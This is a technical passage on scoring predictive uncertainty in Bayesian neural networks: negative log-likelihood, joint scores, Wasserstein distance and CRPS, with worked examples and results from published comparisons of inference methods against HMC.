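Suppose the predictive distribution at $x$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The NLL of an observed output $y$ is

$$-\log q(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The logarithm penalizes width, rising by 0.69 each time $s$ doubles. The fraction penalizes error relative to the stated variance. With a stated standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 1 makes the fraction $1/(2 \times 0.01) = 50$ nats. The logarithm reduces this by only 1.4, for a total of 48.6. With a stated standard deviation of 1, the same error would give a total of 1.4.

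The best width follows from the formula. Let $v$ be the expected squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2]$. The expected NLL is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + v/(2s^2)$, and its derivative with respect to $s^2$ is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2} - \frac{v}{2s^4},$$

which is zero when $s^2 = v$. The best stated variance therefore equals the expected squared error, including any error in the mean. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the mean is off by 1.5, the best stated variance is $0.04 + 2.25 = 2.29$.

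A standard deviation ten times too large adds 1.8 nats to the best achievable NLL, while one ten times too small adds 47. The NLL is therefore good at exposing overconfidence, provided that the mean is wrong somewhere in the test. *Wasserstein Dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020) calls the NLL a hybrid of a performance measure and an uncertainty measure, because a more accurate mean lowers it even if the predicted uncertainty gets no better.

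### Why the true distribution scores best

A score is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. For the NLL this follows from splitting the expected score in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = \underbrace{-\int p^*(y) \log p^*(y)\, dy}_{\text{entropy of the truth}} + \underbrace{\int p^*(y) \log \frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}\, dy}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| q)}.$$

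The entropy does not depend on the prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, because $\log z \le z - 1$ implies $\int p^* \log (q/p^*) \le \int q - \int p^* = 0$, and it is zero only if $q = p^*$. So nobody can improve their expected NLL by reporting a distribution they believe is wrong.

The logarithm is essential to this. If we averaged the density itself, a Gaussian prediction with the right mean would score $1/\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2 + s^2)}$ on average. This is highest at $s = 0$, so the score would reward complete overconfidence. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that the log score is essentially the only strictly proper score that is also local, meaning it uses only the density at the output that occurred.

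The true distribution is unknown, but the average NLL over test outputs estimates the expected NLL, and this estimate converges as the test set grows even if the model is wrong. Deshpande and colleagues give the average an interval of $\pm 2\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{N}$, where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the scores at the $N$ test points. They count one method as better only if the intervals do not overlap. The formula assumes independent test points, so the interval is too narrow in a single gap in the training data, where neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign.

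Because negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best expected score, but the exact predictive distribution may not score best in a test on one function. In the earlier Gaussian process example, three units from the only observation, the exact predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 1.02 and the overconfident approximation has a standard deviation of 0.30, both with a mean of 0.

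| Value of the true function | Expected NLL, true distribution | Expected NLL, exact predictive | Expected NLL, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.19 | 2.04 | 12.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.19 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Average over the prior | −0.19 | 1.44 | 5.5 |

The approximation has the lower NLL whenever the function lies within about 0.45 of zero, which happens for 35% of functions drawn from this prior. For the rest, its NLL is often much higher, so the exact predictive is far better on average. As with coverage, the exact predictive is better on average whenever functions are drawn from the prior, because it then takes the place of $p^*$ in the equation above. NLL is therefore a valid test of inference only when averaged over many such functions.

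### Ten methods against HMC

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) tested this with ten approximate methods. Every method used the same network (one hidden layer of 50 rectified linear units), the same standard Gaussian prior on the weights, and the true noise variance. The reference predictive distribution came from 50,000 rounds of HMC, with the first 40,000 discarded. They ran each method from 20 random initialisations and kept the run that scored best on validation data.

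The methods include mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and a 500-member ensemble. Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), like mean-field variational inference, gives each weight its own Gaussian, but it updates these Gaussians one data point at a time. Black-box α replaces the usual Kullback–Leibler objective with another divergence. Matrix-variate Gaussians, normalising flows and Bayes by Hypernet are variational methods that let the weights depend on each other. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) are samplers that use only a small batch of data in each step.

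There were two regression tasks with one input:

- In the mismatched task, the curve is $0.1x^3$ with noise variance 0.25. The 80 training inputs lie between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, and 200 test inputs cover the whole range from −4 to 4. The prior allows far more variation in the gap than this curve has, since the curve stays within 0.1 of zero there.
- In the matched task, the curve is $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$ with noise variance 0.04. There are 80 training inputs between −6 and −2 and between 2 and 6, and only two between −2 and 2, where the curve dips to about −2.4. The 200 test inputs cover the range from −6 to 6.

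The table gives the results, with log-likelihoods converted to NLL. Widths are averages for the 95% intervals, and error is root mean squared error.

| Method | Mismatched: NLL | Mismatched: width | Matched: NLL | Matched: coverage | Matched: width | Matched: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.42 | 3.09 | 1.40 | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 |
| Mean-field | 0.45 | 3.24 | 41.12 | 46% | 1.67 | 2.33 |
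| PBP | 0.25 | 2.01 | 106.78 | 32% | 0.81 | 2.92 |
| Black-box α | 0.48 | 3.21 | 5.41 | 78% | 6.57 | 1.86 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | 0.34 | 2.45 | 26.69 | 64% | 1.47 | 1.70 |
| Normalising flows | 0.30 | 2.04 | 13.85 | 63% | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 0.34 | 2.31 | 12.55 | 65% | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Dropout | 0.33 | 2.12 | 5.99 | 60% | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| Ensemble | 0.27 | 2.12 | 6.65 | 84% | 1.50 | 0.90 |
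| SGLD | 0.28 | 2.06 | 3.60 | 75% | 1.37 | 0.86 |
| SGHMC | 0.53 | 3.71 | 1.27 | 86% | 2.62 | 1.18 |

In the mismatched task, PBP had the best score. Noise alone requires an interval 1.96 wide, so PBP's average width of 2.01 includes almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though a quarter of the test inputs were in the gap. Its mean happened to be right in the gap because the curve is nearly flat there, while HMC's wide intervals worsened its score. Seven of the ten methods scored better than HMC, the same seven that had narrower intervals. SGHMC, which Yao and colleagues judged most similar to HMC, scored worst. Coverage didn't distinguish the methods, since it was 100% for all of them.

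The test outputs in this task were probably free of noise, because no method had a typical error above 0.3 although the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise-free outputs favour narrow intervals, which makes this result less clear. But PBP would probably have beaten HMC with noisy outputs too, because its predictive distribution was close to the true one, and no distribution has a better expected NLL than the true one.

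In the matched task, the ranking largely reversed. PBP went from first to last, and its intervals contained only 32% of the outputs. Its score is about what the formula gives for a typical error of 2.92 and a stated standard deviation of 0.21, with almost all of it coming from the error term. The ensemble nearly matched HMC in coverage and accuracy but still scored 5 nats worse.

Even here, the NLL doesn't rank the methods by how close they are to HMC. Black-box α scored better than the ensemble, although its error was twice as large and its intervals were more than four times as wide. SGHMC scored slightly better than HMC, but the difference was within the margin of error. HMC's coverage was 86% rather than 95%, so the prior and data are only roughly "matched".

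Two classification tasks gave similar results. On well-separated classes, every method had perfect accuracy, and the overconfident matrix-variate Gaussian scored slightly better than HMC. On harder data, that method had the highest accuracy, 86%, but by far the worst NLL, 2.36 compared with 0.34 for HMC. Yao and colleagues conclude that these scores depend on both how well the model suits the data and how accurate the inference is, without separating the two. They recommend testing inference on synthetic data for which the exact posterior is well calibrated.

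### The same problem in linear regression

Deshpande and colleagues found the same trouble in linear regression with two parameters, for which the exact posterior is available, so it can arise without neural networks or a failure of HMC to converge. They generated 100 points whose noise grows with the input and fitted a model that assumes constant noise. They then took an almost exact approximation to the posterior and increased its variance step by step. Each step moved the approximation further from the exact posterior but improved its score on 10,000 test points, because the wider predictions made up for noise missing from the model.

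The choice affects the scientific conclusion. The exact posterior puts the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, so the input clearly has an effect. The best-scoring approximation puts it between −0.29 and 1.99, which includes zero. SWAG, an off-the-shelf method, behaved the same way without any deliberate inflation. It fits a Gaussian to the weights that an optimiser visits late in training, and the user chooses the optimiser's step size. Of the five step sizes that Deshpande and colleagues tried, the one with the best test score gave the worst approximation to the posterior.

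They also found the effect in a correctly specified model with ten data points, where two inflated posteriors scored clearly better than the exact one. Only about 2.5% of lines drawn from their prior are less probable than the true line in that example. If they had repeated the test with many lines drawn from the prior, the exact posterior would have had the best average score. Their example therefore also shows that a single function is a poor test of inference.

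The NLL estimates how far the approximate predictive distribution is from the true distribution, but the quality of inference depends on how far the approximation is from the exact predictive distribution. The two distances agree only if the exact predictive is close to the truth. A referee pointed out to Deshpande and colleagues that the exact predictive approaches the truth as data accumulate if the model is correct, but this doesn't help far from the training data.

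### When prediction is the goal

A good reply to these criticisms is that few people want a posterior for its own sake, and someone who wants accurate predictions may not care whether the method follows Bayes' rule. Deshpande and colleagues accept this. They note that the usual arguments for acting on the exact posterior assume a correct model, which nobody can count on, and that the NLL may be a compelling measure when the model is wrong. PBP was the better choice for predicting the cubic function of Yao and colleagues.

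The reply is stronger near the data than far from it. A test on inputs like those the system will receive estimates future performance directly, whatever the reason for a good score. But a good score in one gap carries over to another region only if the method would be right there for the same reason. PBP did well on the cubic because the curve happened to be flat in the gap, and with the same prior it did worst on a curve that was not flat. A user who had chosen PBP for its score on the cubic would have had no warning of this. Such a user needs an average score over many functions or held-out regions that resemble the intended use, and overconfidence usually makes that average much worse.

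Even for prediction, the NLL is only one of several measures. In another example, Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to a sine wave. One recovered the wave, with a typical error of 0.36, but its noise variance was fixed far too high. The other predicted a flat line, with a typical error of 0.74, and still had the better NLL. They recommend choosing a score that measures the quantity of interest, such as squared error if one only needs the mean.

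### Scoring several outputs together

The scores so far have been marginal, meaning that they score each output separately. Marginal scores can miss differences in epistemic uncertainty, which *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with two coins. One predictor assigns probability 1 to its coin being fair. The other assigns probability 0.5 to its coin always landing heads and 0.5 to it always landing tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on any single toss, so their marginal NLL is always 0.69. But the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25, while the second gives it 0.5.

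| Outcome of two tosses | NLL, sure the coin is fair | NLL, always heads or always tails |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| One head, one tail | 1.39 | infinite |

The uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric and the uncertainty about the other coin is all epistemic. A joint NLL, which scores several outputs at once, can tell them apart. For a BNN with sampled weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ it is

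$$-\log \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, w_m),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of outputs. Each network has to predict the whole batch before one averages. By the chain rule of probability, the joint NLL also equals the sum of the scores one would get by predicting the outputs one at a time and updating after each. It therefore measures how well the predictor would learn. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that joint predictions are consistent in this sense only if the model updates by Bayes' rule.

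In regression, suppose that two measurements at the same input, far from the training data, both equal 1.5. Two methods each predict a mean of 0 and a total variance of 1.04 for each measurement, so their marginal NLLs are identical. The joint NLL is 4.0 for the method that attributes all the variance to noise, and 1.7 for the method that attributes 0.04 to noise and 1 to uncertainty about the function.

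*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that relying on marginal probabilities alone can lead to poor decisions. In one example, a service recommends two films to a user who may be either of two types. One film suits the first type perfectly and the second not at all, and another does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of success. Two other films each have a 62% chance. Going by marginal probabilities, the service would recommend the latter pair, and more than 10% of the time the user would like neither film. The first pair almost always includes a film the user likes.

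They also prove a general guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact joint predictive to the approximate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the outputs in the batch, acting on the approximation instead of the exact predictive lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The bound is loose. A divergence of 0.01 still allows a loss of 0.14, and above 0.5 the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

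For repeated choices among $K$ actions with unknown success rates, known as a bandit problem, they bound the total reward lost over $T$ rounds by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} K T \log K} + \left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right) T.$$

The first term grows more slowly than $T$, so its average per round approaches zero. The term with $\tau$ is small only for very long batches. With ten actions, $\tau$ must be 5,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per round, so the theorem doesn't justify the batches of ten that people use in practice.

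The evidence for short batches comes from experiments by Osband and colleagues. They used random neural networks to generate classification problems with two inputs and between 1 and 1,000 training points, then scored each method on one output and on ten together. Exact inference would have the best expected score, because the problems come from a known distribution and the scores are averaged over many of them. Averaging over many problems also avoids the objection that one function is a poor test. The loss in the table is the method's NLL minus the NLL of the true class probabilities.

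| Method | Loss on one output | Loss on ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same on single outputs. On ten outputs scored jointly, mean-field inference, ensembles and dropout are still no better than one ordinary network. Adding a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble, so that the members' predictions keep differing where data are scarce, lowers the loss by a quarter. The hypermodel, a network that generates the members of an ensemble, also does well. In bandit problems with 1,000 actions and 50 inputs, the joint loss correlated strongly with the reward lost over 50,000 rounds, while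 the marginal loss had no significant correlation with it. The bandit tests left out the stochastic-gradient sampler because it required too much computation.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The test problems come from networks with the same architecture as the methods under test, which may be why the marginal scores are so close. Every method's settings were also tuned on a sum that included the joint loss, which practitioners rarely do.

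*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) had already argued that joint scores depend too heavily on the marginal predictions to reveal much about correlations. It proposed adjusting each model's marginal predictions to match a reference model's before computing the joint score. Wen and colleagues answer that the unadjusted joint score has a guarantee for decisions and also works for classification. Both sides can be right. In the regression example, modelling the correlation correctly improved the joint score by 2.3 nats, but one badly overconfident prediction can worsen it by 50. Joint scores are informative about correlations when the marginal scores are about equal, as in the Neural Testbed. Otherwise, the adjustment seems useful.

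Joint scores are also less informative when inputs have many dimensions, because randomly chosen test points are then so unlike each other that their outputs are nearly independent, and the joint score reduces to a sum of marginal scores. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, found that with only five input dimensions, batches of 10,000 did not clearly separate an optimal predictor from one that always answered 50%. They proposed dyadic sampling, which picks two random inputs and fills a batch of ten with repeats of those two. This separated the predictors even in high dimensions, though they concede that a poor method could be designed to do well on it. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) also uses dyadic sampling to evaluate predicted preferences.

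### Faults in everyday use

The error term grows with the square of the error, so a few points can dominate the average. In a test of 1,000 points, one error of 5 at a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 adds 1,250 nats to the total and raises the average by 1.25, which is more than most differences between methods on ordinary test sets. Such a point may be the most important one in the test or a typing error in the data. You can't tell which from the average alone, so it is worth plotting the scores against the input.

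The NLL also depends on the noise estimate, which many methods set separately from the epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, as Sicking and colleagues describe it, adds a constant to the variance of the sampled outputs, and this constant needs tuning for each data set. Suppose a method has no epistemic uncertainty, and its expected squared error is 0.04 on the 80% of inputs near the data and 1.04 on the rest. With a noise variance of 0.04, its average NLL is 2.31. Raising the noise variance to 0.24 lowers the NLL to 0.71, although the method still assigns the same variance to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Using the correct variance for each group would give 0.14. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every method the true noise level.

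NLL also depends on how the sampled networks are combined into a density. The four networks from the earlier example predict −2, 0, 1 and 5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. If the output is 3, averaging their densities gives an NLL of 50, while a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as that average gives 2.2. A third option is to average the log densities, which penalises any disagreement between the networks, even where it is justified. An appendix by Yao and colleagues defines the score this way, but the widths they report for HMC on the cubic would then imply an NLL of about 1, not 0.42, so they probably averaged the densities before taking the logarithm.

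Densities also depend on units. Recording an output in centimetres instead of metres adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to every NLL, so only differences between methods on the same data are meaningful. If the outputs are whole numbers, as with wine quality ratings, a method can lower its NLL without limit by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers. Deshpande and colleagues cite two 2005 papers that demonstrated this.

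Like any comparison with held-out data, the NLL needs an observed output for every test input. If an input has only one observed output and it lies far from the predicted mean, the score is the same whether the mean was wrong or the noise happened to be large.

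## Wasserstein distance between predictive distributions

The NLL scores a prediction against an observed output, and a single output far from the training data can make a bad approximation look good by chance. If a reference predictive distribution is available, one can compare the approximate predictive distribution with it directly, without using observed outputs. The Wasserstein distance works well for this in regression because it needs only samples from each distribution and measures their difference in the units of the output.

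### The cost of moving probability

Imagine one distribution as a heap of sand, and the task of shovelling it into the shape of another. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much sand goes from each place $y$ to each place $z$. It must use up the first heap exactly and build the second exactly. The $r$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_r(p, q) = \Big( \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(y, z) \sim \pi}\, |y - z|^r \Big)^{1/r}.$$

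$W_1$ is the average distance the sand travels. $W_2$ is the root mean square distance, so it counts long moves more heavily and is never smaller than $W_1$.

With one output, the cheapest plan keeps the sand in order. If two moves cross, exchanging their destinations never raises the cost. One can therefore take $M$ samples from each distribution, sort both lists, and pair them off:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big|y_{(i)} - z_{(i)}\big|, \qquad W_2^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(y_{(i)} - z_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

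The four networks in the earlier example predicted −2, 0, 1 and 5 at the far input. Suppose that four networks from a method that takes less compute predict 0, 1, 1 and 2. Paired in order, the predictions are 2, 1, 0 and 3 apart, so $W_1$ is 1.5 and $W_2$ is $\sqrt{14/4} \approx 1.87$.

For two Gaussians with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, no samples are necessary:

$$W_2^2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2.$$

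If the means are equal, $W_1$ is about $0.80\,|s_1 - s_2|$.

Now take an input in a gap, where the reference predictive is $\mathcal{N}(0, 2^2)$ and an overconfident approximation gives $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5^2)$.

| Observed output | NLL, reference | NLL, approximation | $W_2$ between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 18.23 | 1.5 |

The output determines which prediction has the better NLL, but the distance is 1.5 either way. It measures how far the approximation is from the reference, but not which is closer to the truth.

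### Choosing the two distributions

People use the distance for several different comparisons:

- An approximate predictive with a reference predictive, input by input. This tests the inference method.
- A prediction with the known distribution that generated synthetic data.
- Standardised residuals, meaning errors divided by the predicted standard deviation, with a standard normal distribution. This tests calibration on real outputs.
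- All the predictions in a held-out region, pooled, with all the outputs observed there.

Comparing a prediction with the known generator looks like the most direct test of all, but far from the data it favours overconfidence. Let the true distribution at $x$ be $\mathcal{N}(f, \sigma^2)$ and the prediction $\mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$. Then

$$W_2^2 = (m - f)^2 + (s - \sigma)^2,$$

and the best choice of $s$ is $\sigma$, however wrong the mean is. Any epistemic uncertainty increases the distance. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the true distribution three units from the observation had mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The exact predictive is 1.71 away from it, and the overconfident approximation, whose 95% interval misses almost every output, is only 1.50 away. Averaging over many functions drawn from the prior does not help, because the term in $s$ doesn't depend on $f$. The NLL behaves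 better here, since its best variance includes the squared error of the mean.

The known generator is still the right target for the aleatoric part of the prediction, which should match only the noise. With equal means, the distance reduces to the difference between the estimated and the true noise level. Few data sets allow this check, and most real ones only allow a check of the total uncertainty. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, test on five groups of data sets, but the true noise is known in only two of them, simulated material deformations and face photographs with several labels each. Their method trains one network for the mean, a second for the noise variance using the squared residuals of the first, and then a BNN with the noise variance held fixed. This gives a separate noise estimate to compare with the true noise where it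 is known.

### Distance to a single label

A real held-out region usually has one observed output, or label, per input. It is tempting to treat that label as a distribution with all its probability at one point and compute the distance to it. Every transport plan then has to move the whole prediction to $y$, so there is nothing to minimise, and

$$W_2^2(q, \delta_y) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\big[(Y - y)^2\big] = (m - y)^2 + s^2.$$

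The smallest value occurs at $s = 0$. Averaging over many outputs adds only the noise variance, so the best prediction is a single point at the true mean, with no uncertainty of any kind. Sicking and colleagues derive the same expression for Monte Carlo dropout trained with squared error, and it explains why this training makes the sub-networks' outputs more alike on the training points.

$W_1$ has the same fault. The distance from $q$ to the label is $\mathbb{E}|Y - y|$, which favours a point at the median. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) corrects this by giving credit for spread:

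$$\mathrm{CRPS}(q, y) = \mathbb{E}|Y - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|Y - Y'|,$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $q$. To see that half the average difference between draws is the right credit, let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the prediction and $G$ that of the truth. When $y$ follows the truth, the expected value of $|Y - y|$ is $\int F(1-G) + G(1-F)$, and the credit equals $\int F(1-F)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

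$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[\mathrm{CRPS}(q, y)\big] = \int (F - G)^2\, dt + \int G(1 - G)\, dt.$$

The second integral does not depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only if $F = G$, so the CRPS is strictly proper.

The table applies both measures to the gap example. The averages assume that outputs follow the reference.

| Prediction | $W_1$ to label, $y=0.1$ | $y=3$ | Average | CRPS, $y=0.1$ | $y=3$ | Average |
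|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, $\mathcal{N}(0, 2^2)$ | 1.60 | 3.12 | 2.26 | 0.47 | 1.99 | 1.13 |
| Approximation, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5^2)$ | 0.41 | 3.00 | 1.64 | 0.12 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| Always exactly 0 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.60 |

The reference ranks last in every column by distance to the label, but first by average CRPS. The CRPS penalises overconfidence only mildly, however. The approximation's average CRPS is 0.23 output units worse than the reference's, whereas its average NLL is 6.1 nats worse. For a fixed prediction, the CRPS grows linearly with a large error, while the Gaussian NLL grows with its square. The CRPS is therefore less sensitive to typing errors in the data, but also less likely to expose a method that is rarely but disastrously overconfident.

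Using several labels per input reduces the bias towards narrow predictions but doesn't remove it. A few labels only roughly approximate the distribution they came from, and a prediction narrower than that distribution is closer to them on average. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation that minimises the expected squared $W_2$ to the labels is zero with one label, 45% of the true value with two, and 87% with ten.

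Wasserstein dropout, the training method that Sicking and colleagues propose, avoids the trap differently. They want the spread of the sub-networks to match the noise in the data, which requires the spread of the outputs at each training input. They have only one output there, so they use the sub-networks' own mean squared distance from the label instead. For a data point with error $e = m - y$, the loss becomes

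$$e^2 + \Big[ s - \sqrt{e^2 + s^2} \Big]^2.$$

A point prediction with error $e$ has a loss of $2e^2$. For a fixed error, the loss falls towards $e^2$ as the spread increases, so wherever errors remain, training no longer favours a collapse of the sub-networks.

### Pooling a whole region

Another way around having a single label per input is to pool all the outputs in a held-out region into one distribution, pool draws from the predictions in the same way, and measure the distance between the two. This gives both distributions plenty of points, but it discards the information about which prediction belongs to which input. For example, if the true function in the gap is $f(x) = x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and a method predicts $-x$ with the right noise, both pools have the same distribution and the distance is zero, although the typical error of the mean is 1.15. A small pooled distance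 is therefore a necessary but very weak condition for good predictions in the region.

Standardised residuals compare each prediction with its own output. Sicking and colleagues compute $r_i = (m_i - y_i)/s_i$ at every test point and measure $W_1$ between these values and a standard normal distribution. If the predictions are right, the distance is close to zero. They prefer it to the usual calibration error, which compares quantiles and stops increasing once the predictions are bad enough. $W_1$ keeps growing with overconfidence, and is 7.2 if the predicted standard deviations are ten times too small.

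The distance is also bounded for underconfident predictions. As the predicted standard deviations increase, the normalized residuals approach zero, and the distance from a point mass at zero to a standard normal is only 0.80. (Sicking and colleagues give this limit as 1, which is the value for $W_2$.) A method whose predicted standard deviations are always ten times too large scores 0.72, so a moderately large value could come from slight overconfidence or severe underconfidence.

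They applied the measure to 14 regression data sets, using both random splits and two kinds of held-out region. For the held-out regions, they sorted the points by either the output or the first principal component, the direction in input space along which the data vary most, and cut them into chunks, for example ten. They trained on all but one chunk and tested on the one left out. Leaving out an inner chunk tests interpolation, and leaving out an outer chunk tests extrapolation. The table gives averages over data sets and, for the held-out chunks, also over the types of split. Outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

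| Method | $W_1$ of residuals, random split | $W_1$ of residuals, held-out chunks | Typical error, held-out chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein dropout | 0.43 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble with noise outputs | 0.54 | 5.89 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble without noise outputs | 1.63 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| SWAG | 1.85 | 3.82 | 0.64 |

The errors are nearly the same for all five, so the differences come mainly from the predicted widths. The ensemble whose members also predict the noise was the second best of these on random splits and by far the worst on held-out chunks. A few extreme cases may explain much of this, because its average is well above its median. A single network with a noise output averaged about two million even on random splits, presumably because it predicted a standard deviation of almost zero at some points where it was wrong.

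Even the best value on the held-out chunks, 1.20, is poor. If the residuals were Gaussian with mean zero, it would mean that the predicted standard deviations were 2.5 times too small. The test itself is partly responsible, because holding out the points with the highest outputs favours points with positive noise, so even the true distribution's residuals would not be centred on zero. Sorting by the inputs avoids this.

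Pooling residuals can also hide errors that offset each other. If the predicted standard deviations are twice as large as they should be for half the inputs and a third too small for the other half, the residuals have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Each half's residuals are 0.40 from the standard normal, but the pooled residuals are only 0.14 away. To assess uncertainty far from the data, it is therefore better to compute the distance on those inputs alone.

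### Marking regions by disagreement

*Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, uses the distance to divide the input space before testing calibration. It counts a prediction as trustworthy if it lies close to training data and matches the distribution of the outputs. The procedure for one input and one output has two stages.

1. Train a BNN with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets the length of each slide automatically. Train a second BNN on the same data with a cheaper method.
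2. Compute $W_1$ between the two predictive distributions at every test input.
3. Sort the distances by input and smooth them with a moving average over 50 neighbours.
4. Cut the input range wherever the smoothed distance exceeds a critical value. The critical value starts at the smallest distance and rises until every region except the outermost two contains a minimum number of test points. Split any region with at least twice that number.
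5. In each region, test whether the predictions match the observed outputs, with a 1% chance of rejecting correct predictions.

They use two tests. One averages the squared standardised residuals, which should give about 1. With 200 test points, an average below 0.76 means the predicted uncertainty is too large, and one above 1.28 means it is too small or the mean is biased. The other counts how many outputs lie inside the 95% intervals and, with 200 points, accepts any number from 181 to 197. The squared-residual test is stricter but assumes Gaussian errors, so they test that assumption separately.

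The training data for the first experiment were 2,000 points drawn from $y = x^3$, with inputs between −5 and 5 and a noise standard deviation of 3, minus the central 30%. The 2,400 test inputs ran from −6 to 6. The methods that needed less computation were mean-field variational inference, PBP, and two methods based on Kalman filters, which update a Gaussian over the weights as data arrive. All four failed on inputs below −5 or above 5. In the central gap, where there were no training data, mean-field inference and PBP were calibrated, but both Kalman methods were overconfident or biased in at least one region.

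This result is only weak evidence about their epistemic uncertainty, because the cubic stays within 3.4 of zero in the gap, barely more than one standard deviation of the noise. A method that predicted zero throughout the gap, with the noise as its only uncertainty, would have an average squared residual of about 1.18 and would usually pass too. PBP did well on the cubic of Yao and colleagues for a similar reason.

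Extrapolation was a harder test because the cubic climbs steeply there. Even a straight line tangent to the curve at 5 would be 16 too low at 6, which is more than five standard deviations of the noise.

The second experiment used 500 noisy training points from $y = x + \sin^2(x)$, with $x$ between −2 and 2 and no gap, and 1,000 test inputs from −3 to 3. The procedure again identified all the regions without training data. In one region, the squared-residual test accepted one Kalman method's predictions but rejected some of the other Kalman method's predictions that were about as far from the truth. The check for Gaussian errors showed that the test did not apply there.

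Their definition of trustworthiness also conflicts with the purpose of a BNN far from the data. The tests compare the prediction with the true distribution, which has no epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the exact predictive has variance 1.04 at the far input. If the function is roughly constant at 0.5 across a region there, the average squared residual is 0.28, and the test rejects the exact predictive for being too wide. The test would accept the exact predictive for only about 13% of functions drawn from the prior. A rejection therefore correctly identifies a region where the network did not learn the true distribution, but it doesn't show that the network should have been less uncertain.

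The first stage assumes that two inference methods will disagree where training data are absent. Walker and colleagues do not test this directly, since their plots show the distance from the predictions to the true process, not the distance between the two BNNs. The Gaussian process example suggests that the assumption's validity depends on how much the faster method underestimates uncertainty. If that method shrinks the epistemic standard deviation to a third of the right value, $W_1$ is 0.06 at the observed input and 0.50 three units away, so disagreement marks the unfamiliar input. But if it is only 5% too narrow, $W_1$ three units away is 0.04, which is about as large as the chance difference between the means of 1,000 samples from each method. If the approximation were perfect, $W_1$ would be zero at both inputs.

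Disagreement therefore depends both on where the data are and on how accurate the method that needs less computation is. Two methods with the same fault could agree in a gap in the data, and a method that fits badly could disagree with the sampler in the middle of the data. One of the Kalman methods was too uncertain in two regions that seem, from their position, to contain training data. The second stage reduces this problem because a region still has to pass the calibration tests. Those tests need outputs from the region, however, so the procedure can't validate predictions where there are no measurements. With one input, counting the training points would be a simpler way to identify empty regions. Walker and colleagues list doing without the second BNN as future work.

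### Measuring approximations against a reference

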